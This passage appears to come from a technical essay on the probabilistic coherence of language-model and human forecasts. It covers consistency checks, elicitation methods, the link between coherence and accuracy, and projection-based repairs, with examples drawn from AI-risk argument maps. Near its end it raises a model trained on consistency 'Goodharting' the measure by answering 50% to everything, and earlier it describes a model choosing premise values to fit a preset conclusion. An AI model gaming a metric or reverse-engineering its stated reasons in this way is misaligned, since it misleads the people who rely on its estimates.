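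The high rate in separate chats is partly due to the yes/no scoring. Filbry and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, and a model that answers 30% in one chat and 35% in the next fails, though by much less than the Taiwan answers do. At least one pair of rewordings is also inexact, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini and Gemma gave the higher probability to striking it down, which is wrong whether or not the two wordings are treated as equivalent. But Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which may be sensible.

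Newer models are much more consistent across separate sessions. In Potash's tests, the models' direct answers differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models could not see their answers from other calls, so they could not have copied them or adjusted new answers to fit.

His conditions were favourable, however, because every call included the same records, which contained all the relevant evidence. On some questions the prompt even stated every probability, so the task was just a calculation. The gaps were generally largest where a claim was true only if several linked claims were all true and the prompt described the reliability of the evidence in words. On these questions the average gap in log-odds was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, or roughly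 4, 6 and 15 percentage points near 50%. Arguments about AI risk usually resemble these questions more than they resemble calculations.

### Which number counts as the model's answer

The result also depends on how the researcher gets a probability from the model. One method is to ask the model to write a number. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply.

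Li and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3.8-27B with the same questions. They took 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the probabilities came from the first word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them down.

The two methods also produced errors in opposite directions. First-word probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to about 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both. Written probabilities added up to about 1.05, and the model was more likely to accept both. Someone using only one method could have concluded that Qwen rejects too much or that it accepts too much, but either result would have reflected the method as much as the model.

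Written numbers aren't necessarily a better measure of the model's beliefs. Qwen used only eight different values in 960 answers, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. A model that usually writes 0.95 for likely things and 0.05 for unlikely ones will often satisfy the negation rule by accident, since the two add up to 1. Qwen broke the rule less often than Jev, the model in the same study that returns probabilities instead of text, but its failures were much larger.

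A third method uses the model's internal activity instead of its output. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from that activity whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. It covered 12 models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The probabilities for two statements, and for one given the other, typically needed an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062 to become coherent.

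This might mean the models' internal states are more coherent than their answers. But Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditional statements on labels that already followed the logic they later tested, so part of the coherence may have come from the probe. Their measure also differs too much from the gap Li and colleagues used for a direct comparison.

### One view, or later answers made to fit

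There are two possible explanations for why a model's answers agree better when it gives them together. Suppose a language model gives a treaty a probability of 0.60 in one session and gives no treaty 0.55 in another. If both questions come up in one conversation, the model might form a single estimate and base both answers on it, such as 0.52 and 0.48. Or it might answer 0.60 as before, then subtract that from 1 to get 0.40. Both pairs sum to 1, so a coherence check can't show which process produced the answers.

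The single view seems to better explain what happened when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once. GPT-OSS-120B can reason before answering, so it could have estimated the four basic ranges and added them to get the probabilities of the other ten events. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models may forecast more coherently when led to reason across events. Adding a second question wasn't enough to help, since pairs with a weaker logical relation made the answers worse.

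Filbry and colleagues instead asked their questions one after another in the same dialogue, with the earlier questions and answers still visible. The model had to give its first number before it saw the next question, so it could adapt only its later answers. When the scenarios had increasingly demanding thresholds, it could pass without a settled view by never giving a number higher than the last one.

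Filbry and colleagues conclude that models fail across conversations because they lack a lasting common representation, not because they can't apply elementary rules of probability. Their claim about the rules is convincing on either explanation, because a model has to know a rule to adjust its answer to fit it.

Several other experiments show that earlier answers have a strong pull on later ones, although not all of them concern probabilities:

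- In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), researchers gave models advice about a question they had already answered. The models changed their minds 17% of the time when their own first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden.
- For *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), researchers replaced a model's earlier replies about a video with a consistent wrong answer. All six models then did worse on the final question, by between 2 and 29 percentage points.
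- Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, had GPT-4o estimate unknown values from a few data points. When it produced the values together, they fitted each other better than when it produced them one at a time, but they fitted the original data less well.

The last result is the most worrying for argument maps. The model's answers became more consistent with each other but less faithful to the evidence, so an auditor who checked only coherence would have preferred the worse answers.

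Simply putting questions in the same request may not change the answers. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text together, and its answers changed no more than when they repeated a single question. This could be because Jev handles each question separately, but its design isn't public.

### An experiment to separate them

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave and then gave them tasks that tested the behaviour. Within one conversation, the models' stated intentions about giving in to other people's opinions correlated at 0.47 with their behaviour. When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation was −0.07, so the agreement had depended on the models seeing their earlier statements. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, which suggests that something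 more stable lay behind both the statements and the behaviour.

An experiment on probabilities could use the same idea. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that, in separate sessions, gives a probability of 0.60 to a treaty and 0.55 to no treaty. The numbers are invented.

| Test | If the model forms a single view | If it fits later answers to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ask both questions in one conversation, in each order | About 0.52 for a treaty in either order | 0.60 for a treaty if that question comes first, 0.45 if it comes second |
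| Show both questions in every session but request only one answer | The answers still add up to about 1 | 0.60 and 0.55, as before |
| Replace the model's first answer with 0.80 for a treaty | It keeps about 0.48 for no treaty, or corrects the 0.80 | 0.20 for no treaty |

The third test is probably the most informative, because it separates the two answers by the largest amount. It needs a control, since a sensible forecaster might give some weight to her own earlier estimate in case she had a good reason for it. The experimenter could show other copies of the model the same 0.80, presented as a stranger's estimate, and compare the effect. The second test is less reliable for models that reason before they answer, because they could privately answer the other question first and then adjust to that answer.

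Andrews and Sarkar randomized the order of the events each time they asked about all 14 together, so their stored answers could already support a version of the first test. They report only how incoherent the answers were, not how the answers varied with the order.

It would also help to repeat the joint questions in fresh sessions. A model might form a single view within each session but a different one each time, perhaps 0.52 for a treaty today and 0.35 tomorrow. Each session would pass the coherence check, and so would their average, because an average of coherent sets of credences is itself coherent. The experimenter would have to measure how much the credences differed between sessions to detect the problem.

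### Filling in a map in one pass

Language models that fill in an argument map are usually given the whole map, and often write all the numbers in one reply. Asking for consistent numbers, as Meyer did for AMTAIR, is reasonable if the aim is a map that people can calculate with. But passing a coherence check is then weak evidence that the model's estimates are stable, because every number it had to match was already in its context.

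Suppose a model rates the premises T, K and M from the first section in separate sessions and gives them their original values of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50, which imply a probability of 0.12 that all three are true. In a single pass, the model might instead start by writing 0.05 for all three together, perhaps because that figure often appears in discussions of AI risk. It could then give the premises values of 0.80, 0.25 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.05. The map would pass every test, but the premises would no longer be reasons for the conclusion, because the model would have chosen their values to fit it. A reader couldn't tell this from the finished map.

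A better procedure is to have the model fill in the map in one pass and then ask it for some of the same numbers again in fresh sessions. If it then gives 0.30 and 0.50 for K and M, the person using the map knows that the original values of 0.25 depended on what else was on the page. The probability of the conclusion is the most useful number to ask for separately, because the model's training data probably includes people's estimates of it. Producing the map twice, once with the conclusion first and once with it last, would also help.

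The separate sessions need the same definitions and source text as the original, or the model may give different answers because it has understood "takes control" differently. They should leave out any mention of the user's opinion. If a remark about a phone battery can make forecasts of a stock less coherent, a remark such as "I'm very worried about AI" could plausibly do the same to a map of AI risk. Opinion is harder to remove from the source text, because an essay that argues for a high or low risk contains the author's attitude along with the evidence.

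## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

Anyone can score a forecaster's coherence today, without waiting for the outcomes needed to score accuracy. Coherence scores would therefore be very useful if they could substitute for accuracy scores.

The best possible probabilities for a set of events must fit a single distribution. Since the arbitrage profit is the smallest adjustment that makes credences coherent, a profit of 0.05 means that at least one credence is 5 percentage points or more from its best value. But a profit of zero is compatible with any amount of error, so whether coherent forecasters are usually more accurate is an empirical question.

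### Correlations across language models

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions that had resolved by late August 2024. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. All the figures use the logarithmic measure.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
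| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The Cond check, which compares P(A) × P(B|A) with P(A and B), predicted forecasters' accuracy very well on both sets of questions. The Negation check predicted it fairly well on one set, but on the other, forecasters that broke the rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

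The correlations also depend on the choice of measure. For the same forecasts, switching to the frequentist measure raises the correlation for ExpEvidence on the forecasting sites from 0.20 to 0.77, and the correlation for all ten checks together from 0.62 to 0.85.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship in their stock-return test, which included much newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They ranked 15 models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the largest profit was about a hundred times the smallest. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy.

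The narrow range suggests why the correlation is high. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the data and always used that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, so knowledge could improve the models' accuracy only slightly, and they differed mostly in how much error, such as incoherence, they added to sensible base rates. The correlation would probably be lower on questions where some forecasters know much more than others. Several of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates, which may have affected their accuracy scores.

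### General ability and small samples

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may be better at both forecasting and arithmetic. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks.

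The kind of knowledge MMLU measures can't explain the whole relationship between consistency and accuracy in these data. If it were the only link, the correlation between consistency and accuracy would equal the correlation between consistency and MMLU multiplied by the correlation between MMLU and accuracy. That product can't exceed 0.55 on the forecasting sites, but the correlation between Cond and accuracy reached 0.92. A better measure of ability might explain more, since MMLU is imperfect and Paleka and colleagues had to use approximate scores for some forecasters.

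The sample is also small, with 15 forecasters, and six models appear twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning in writing. Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, since including very bad forecasters would have made the correlations look stronger. Even with 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 correlation on news questions would be about −0.05 to 0.81. The interval for negation on the same questions would be −0.75 to 0.21, so that negative correlation may be due to chance. The 0.92 correlation for Cond is much more certain, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.97, though it is the highest of ten results and so is probably slightly inflated by chance.

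Zhu, Newall and colleagues found that more coherent people were also more accurate. They explained this with a model in which people judge a probability by drawing mental samples, such as imagined or remembered cases. In a simple version, someone who imagines ten cases in which an event has a 50% chance of happening will typically misjudge that chance by about 16 percentage points. If she imagines ten new cases to judge the chance that it won't happen, her two answers will typically add up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. With a hundred cases each time, the errors fall to about 5 and 7 points. Drawing more samples makes her both more accurate and more coherent, although neither improvement causes the other.

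If coherence and accuracy share a common cause, an auditor can still use coherence to compare forecasters. But adjusting a forecaster's numbers until they are coherent may do little to make them more accurate, because the adjustment doesn't change that cause.

### Why conditional checks may be more informative

A model can pass the negation check by detecting the word "not" and subtracting from 100%, or by answering 50% to every question, but a constant 50% fails Cond. To pass Cond with varied answers, a forecaster has to judge how much A affects B and apply the same judgment when asked about A and B together. Forecasting connected events accurately also requires this skill.

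This explanation fits only part of the table. ExpEvidence also uses conditional credences, but by the logarithmic measure it is almost unrelated to accuracy. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes And, yet And has the third-highest correlation on the forecasting sites. The three checks that did well on both sets of questions all use the probability that several things will happen together, so perhaps weak forecasters differ from strong ones by overestimating such probabilities.

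A model that is nearly certain of everything also passes Cond easily, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found this problem in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* when they measured one Qwen model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. Their methods included asking the model how confident it was, and posing each question 16 times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence.

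One study gave a model two-step questions, such as one about the birthplace of a film's director, and then the second step alone with the director's name supplied. Confidence was expected to be at least as high on the second step. The model's stated confidence broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, compared with 31% for confidence estimated from repeated answers. But on a separate set of questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.778, compared with 0.251 for repeated answers, where 0 is perfect. Stated confidence looked more coherent but was far less accurate, because the model nearly always said it was certain. A different check revealed the problem. When the model gave several different answers to one question, its stated confidences in them should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average.

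The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to Smith being the director, and has learned that Smith was born in France. If the question then states that the director is Jones, whose birthplace the model hasn't learned, its confidence about where the director was born should fall. Matta and colleagues would count this drop as a violation, even though it breaks no axiom of probability.

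### Better calibration without better coherence

Matta and colleagues also told a small Llama model to think step by step. Its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but its confidence still changed by an average of 0.488 between different wordings of the same question, barely less than the 0.498 before. This is good evidence that calibration can improve while a serious inconsistency remains.

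The paper's other results are more mixed than its abstract, which reports that such interventions leave structural violations unchanged. Thinking step by step also reduced the average gap on the product-rule test from 0.244 to 0.144. A Llama model with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365) but a 15% larger product-rule gap. The product-rule test has the same weakness as the Smith and Jones example, so the result for rewordings is more convincing.

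*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) similarly reports that good calibration does not guarantee consistent behaviour. In a simulated prediction market, models often bet against their own confident predictions, and stronger, better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones.

### Weighting people by their coherence

Researchers have also used coherence to weight the judgments of human forecasters. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked each person for a few extra, logically related probabilities, then used these to adjust the person's answers and set their weight in the group average. The resulting average was up to 30% better than a simple average.

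The participants in their general-knowledge experiments were 58 psychology students, despite the word "expert" in the title. Each student gave probabilities for four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In one experiment, the students went through all the other topics before returning to a related statement. In the other, they rated the four statements together.

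Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers to find out how much the weighting contributes by itself. One of their formulas gives a person the weight

e^(−β × d)

where d is the distance from her answers to the nearest coherent set and β controls how severely the formula penalises incoherence. Suppose one student gives 0.90 to Armstrong, 0.05 to Aldrin and 0.95 to "one of the two". Her answers are coherent, so her weight is 1. Another gives 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90. The nearest coherent answers are 0.60, 0.40 and 1.00, at a distance of about 0.17, so with β = 10 his weight is about 0.18. The weighted average for Armstrong is then about 0.85, whereas a simple average of the adjusted answers would be 0.75.

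Weighting reduced the average error by at most 21.4% compared with equal weights, after the same adjustment to everyone's answers. That best result came from simulated groups of 100, which Collins and colleagues created by repeatedly drawing from the same students.

Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the answer will be coherent without trying, because correct answers are always coherent. Someone who doesn't know it can still make her numbers add up if she sees the statements together, but this is much harder when dozens of other questions separate them. An auditor who wants to predict the accuracy of language models should therefore ask about related statements in separate sessions. Asking about them all in one conversation makes the answers more coherent, but probably removes much of the information about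 which model knows more.

Coherence weighting can give too much weight to two kinds of people. Some are confident and wrong, such as a student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon. Others have no idea and answer 50% to both a statement and its denial, which Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Weighting worked better when Karvetski and colleagues ignored the rule that a statement and its denial must add up to 100%. Checking this rule, the negation check, was also an unreliable guide to the accuracy of language models.

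Collins and colleagues also tried weighting each student by her coherence on the other 59 topics. The gains were much smaller, and almost disappeared when students had rated related statements together. Coherence helped identify who knew the answer to a particular question, but was a poor guide to who was generally well informed. Coherence on other questions was a better guide in a second task, where people calculated probabilities from statistics they were given, because the same reasoning produced both coherent and correct answers.

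### From months to decades

The questions from Paleka and colleagues resolved within months, and those from Andrews and Sarkar concerned the next trading day. Many estimates of AI risk concern outcomes decades away.

Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that their results extend to longer horizons, and there are good reasons to take this seriously. The arithmetic at the start of this section doesn't depend on dates, so a large arbitrage profit counts against credences about 2070 as much as against credences about next month. Long-range arguments also depend heavily on conditional credences, and the checks for chains of these were among the most correlated with accuracy. A forecaster who can't combine two steps in a question about next month is unlikely to combine six correctly in an argument about the century.

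The case against is stronger when someone treats good coherence as evidence of accuracy. Coherence indicated knowledge among the students because some of them knew the answers. Perhaps nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten. If so, there are no experts for a coherence check to identify, and it may instead select people who are good at arithmetic or very sure of themselves. The weak link between topics is another problem, because a model that is coherent about stock returns may have no useful information about AI takeover. Paleka et al. warn more generally that a forecaster's results on test questions are hard to extrapolate to real-world forecasting.

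A correlation between coherence and accuracy also only compares forecasters with each other. If every language model has learned the same mistaken assumption about AI from its training data, the most coherent model may be the most accurate of the group and still be badly wrong.

Finally, the Brier score is a poor guide to small probabilities. If the right probability of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a Brier score only 0.008 worse than one who says 1%, which is a smaller penalty than for saying 40% when the right probability is 50%. The correlations could therefore be similar even if coherent forecasters were no better at telling a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and that difference matters a great deal when the risk is extinction.

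A serious inconsistency is therefore a good reason to distrust an AI risk estimate at any horizon, but passing the checks is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. The questions about events up to 2028 will allow a better test if researchers record many models' answers now. In 2029, they can check whether the more coherent models were also more accurate about events two years away.

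## Changing the numbers to remove an inconsistency

If coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, adjusting a forecaster's numbers to make them coherent might improve her accuracy. A program can do this automatically, usually by *projection*, which replaces incoherent credences with the nearest coherent set without using the reasons behind them. The treaty forecaster's Brier score improved under both outcomes when she moved towards the nearest coherent pair. Projection guarantees that the overall Brier score of any incoherent set will improve, whatever the outcome.

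### The dominance theorem

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that de Finetti distinguished two senses of coherence. Credences are coherent in the first sense if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and in the second if no rival set of credences is certain to get a better Brier score. One set of credences *dominates* another if it scores better in every possible outcome.

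In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version of the second idea. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and no set dominates a coherent one. The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. The 2007 paper left open whether the rule has to be continuous, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which other rules give similar results.

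The proof for the Brier score is geometric. We treat the credences in n statements as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each statement. Each atom is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. If an atom is the actual outcome, the total squared error is the squared distance from the credences to that atom. The coherent sets of credences are the weighted averages of the atoms. They form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

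1. Let f be an incoherent set of credences, g the nearest coherent set and v any atom.
2. The angle at g between the lines to f and to v is at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would lead closer to f. That step would stay inside the region, so g would not have been the nearest point.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at g satisfies |f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².
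4. The total squared error of g is therefore lower than that of f by at least |f − g|², whichever atom is the actual outcome.

The same argument works if v is any other coherent point. The correct probabilities are coherent, so projection always moves the credences as a whole closer to them.

The other half of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper rule. Someone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any other set, so no other set can score at least as well in every outcome.

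The guarantee can fail if the scoring rule is not proper. Under absolute error, for example, the treaty forecaster's credences of 0.60 and 0.55 have a total error of 0.95 if there is a treaty and 1.05 if there isn't. These totals add up to 2, as they do for any coherent pair, so no coherent pair can have a lower error than hers in both cases.

### Who benefits from the guarantee

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. The table gives the sum of the squared errors rather than their average.

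| Outcome | Both forecasts, before | Both forecasts, after | First forecast, before | First forecast, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |

The total improves in all three outcomes, and the smallest improvement is 0.005, the squared distance the credences moved. But the first forecast gets worse in the last outcome. If 0.40 was the right probability for a 1% win, changing it to 0.45 raises its expected squared error from 0.2400 to 0.2425.

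If the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, projection would move the first forecast away from its correct value, and all of the benefit would come from the second. If they were 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts would improve. The expected total falls by 0.015 in either case, so even a large improvement in the total wouldn't show that a particular forecast had improved.

The forecaster could also have left the first number alone and lowered the second to 0.40. This change isn't guaranteed to reduce her total error, which would rise from 0.61 to 0.72 if the candidate won by 5% or more. But it would be better than projection if the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30. Projection is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which number is wrong, but anyone who does know can usually do better.

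This matters more when one statement is much more important than the others. Suppose an author divides the future into three cases and gives 2% to human extinction from AI, 58% to serious but recoverable harm and 60% to neither, for a total of 120%. Projection subtracts the same amount from each until one reaches zero, then takes the rest equally from the other two. This leaves 0% for extinction, 49% for recoverable harm and 51% for neither.

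The guarantee holds even here. If AI did cause extinction, her total squared error would be 1.50 instead of 1.66, because she gave less probability to the two cases that didn't happen. But her forecast of extinction, which is probably the only number most readers wanted, would be worse, because her probability of extinction would now be zero.

Other methods would have kept the extinction estimate above zero. Dividing each number by 1.2 leaves it at about 1.7%. Choosing the nearest coherent set by the logarithmic score leaves it at about 1.4%, because that score gives an infinite penalty to a probability of zero if the event happens. The theorem also covers the logarithmic repair, but there it guarantees only a better logarithmic score. An author who uses projection therefore has to say which measure of distance she used, especially if some of her credences are small.

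### One failed check, several repairs

A failed check shows that some numbers conflict, but not which of them is wrong. For example, let T again be the claim that developers build transformative AI, and K the claim that AI systems take control of the world. K requires T in this map, so P(K) must equal P(T) × P(K|T). The author gives 0.50 to T, 0.40 to K given T and, when asked directly, 0.30 to K, but the first two numbers imply that P(K) is 0.20.

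She also gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if AI systems take control, 20% if developers build them but they don't take control, and 0% if nobody builds them. The map's final result depends on how she resolves the conflict.

| Repair | T | K given T | K | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the conclusion K | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Raise the premise T | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Raise the conditional credence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
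| Change all three, with the smallest total of squared changes | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All four repaired maps pass every coherence check, but the highest estimated probability of catastrophe is one and a half times the lowest. Choosing among them requires knowledge about AI, such as whether 0.50 was too pessimistic about technical progress. An author who wanted a high or low estimate could pick the repair that gives it, and a reader who saw only the finished map couldn't tell. Publishing the original numbers alongside the repaired ones would help.

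If only one number was wrong, the adjustment in the last row changes two that were right, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. The proof of the guarantee also doesn't cover this adjustment, because the coherent values for T, K given T, and K don't form a convex region. For example, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are both coherent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), breaks the product rule.

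The result of projection also depends on how many times the map repeats a claim. If the election forecaster had given 0.50 to three wordings of the question about a 5% win, projection would have moved all her answers to 0.475 instead of 0.45, even though the two extra wordings contain no new evidence about the election.

### Repairing people's forecasts

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed projection in 2006 as a way to combine a panel's forecasts. They called it the *coherent approximation principle*. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the idea behind it as "minimal mutilation" of what the experts said. Ordinary averaging works well if every expert is coherent and answers every question, but *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* notes that real experts may do neither. For example, if one expert gives only P(A) = 0.3 and another gives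 only P(A and B) = 0.4, each is coherent individually, but their combined answers are not.

Exact projection is NP-hard in general, so it can take far too long for a large panel. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a faster approximation in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Their program repairs small groups of related forecasts, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", one at a time, and goes through the whole list several times. No pass can make the total Brier score worse, however the forecast events turn out. The program needed about 10 seconds for a panel with 1,598 forecasts, while an earlier method took hours. Its answers may still be incoherent as a whole, because it only makes each small group coherent.

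They tested it on five panels. Each person had given probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations of two events. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Subject of the forecasts | People | Original answers | Each person repaired separately | Plain average of the panel | Whole panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
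| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately reduced the Brier score by 9% to 19%. The theorem already guaranteed that the scores wouldn't get worse, so only the size of the improvement is new information. Better evidence comes from a second measure, the average probability given to true events minus the average given to false ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this measure will improve, but it rose on all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks.

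Even after repair, individuals' forecasts for stocks and for Houston scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. On four of the five panels, the plain average also beat the individual repaired forecasts, so including other people's opinions helped more than making one person's forecasts consistent.

An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts shows more clearly what repair can and can't do. The analysts read about four fictional tribes, including each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were among its members. They then read a description of a detained man and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% among analysts who used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses and 154% among those who didn't. This difference may be due to chance.

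Two of the four tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The analysts also gave probabilities for those two groups, and these added up to 95% and 98% on average. Checking only "friendly" and "hostile" would have missed the much larger inconsistency in the probabilities for the four individual tribes.

The researchers compared the analysts' answers with probabilities calculated from the information supplied, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe. Projection cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, about 35%. Dividing each answer by the total cut it slightly more, to 0.13.

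Most of the analysts' gain in accuracy probably came from shrinking totals that were far too high. When the researchers applied projection to random numbers, the error fell by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. In another comparison, shuffling each analyst's numbers among the tribes increased the error only from 0.13 to 0.16, so the answers contained little information about which tribe was more likely.

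The calculated probabilities were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the average analyst's error after projection. Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, but repeating each tribe's share of the population would have given about the same error.

### Repairing a language model's forecasts

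Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that repairs a language model's answers as it gives them. When asked a question, the program writes related questions, such as the question's negation, and asks the model all of them, along with the original. It then replaces the model's answers with the coherent set found using the team's logarithmic arbitrage measure, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question.

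The repaired answers can still be inconsistent, because the program repairs each question using a different set of related questions. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program combines the first two answers to get about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two to get about 0.65 for the first paraphrase, so the two still differ by about 0.10. Repeating the process on its own output brings them closer, but the cost grows very quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten checks would cost about two cents per question for one round and $2,500 per question for four.

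They therefore tested only a few versions, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The table shows the average violations and the Brier score on news questions after four rounds of repair. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Measured on | No repair | Repaired with Negation | Repaired with Paraphrase | Repaired with both | Repaired with ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
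| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version did better on the checks used to repair it. The Negation version reduced its Negation violations by almost 90%, but its violations of Cond more than doubled and its forecasts became less accurate.

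Fixing one relation can break another. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to A, 0.50 to B given A and 0.20 to "A and B", which satisfies the product rule. It also gives 0.60 to "not both A and B", although its 0.20 for "A and B" implies 0.80. The Negation repair raises "A and B" to about 0.29, a compromise between 0.20 and the 0.40 implied by the negated answer. If the other answers don't change, the model now breaks the product rule. The only error may have been in its answer to the negated question.

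The lower accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the guarantee covers the original question and its negation together, but Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy only on the original questions. If the repair made those forecasts worse, GPT-4o-mini was probably less accurate on the negated questions, and the repair spread those errors to the originals. GPT-5.1 shows a similar weakness in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, with a Brier score of 0.176 on negated questions and 0.152 on the originals. In the same tests, projection removed every violation but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%.

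The ExpEvidence version did better, reducing average violations on all ten checks and improving the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues had expected this version to help because it takes into account how other events would affect the forecast. Some of the benefit may come from combining more of the model's answers, which reduces random error. They tested one small model and a few versions, and concluded that repair did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it hadn't targeted.

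They also warn that a model trained to be consistent could "Goodhart" the measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A model rewarded only for passing the easier checks could learn to answer 50% to every question. Consistency correlated with accuracy in models that had not been trained to pass these checks, and such training might remove the correlation.

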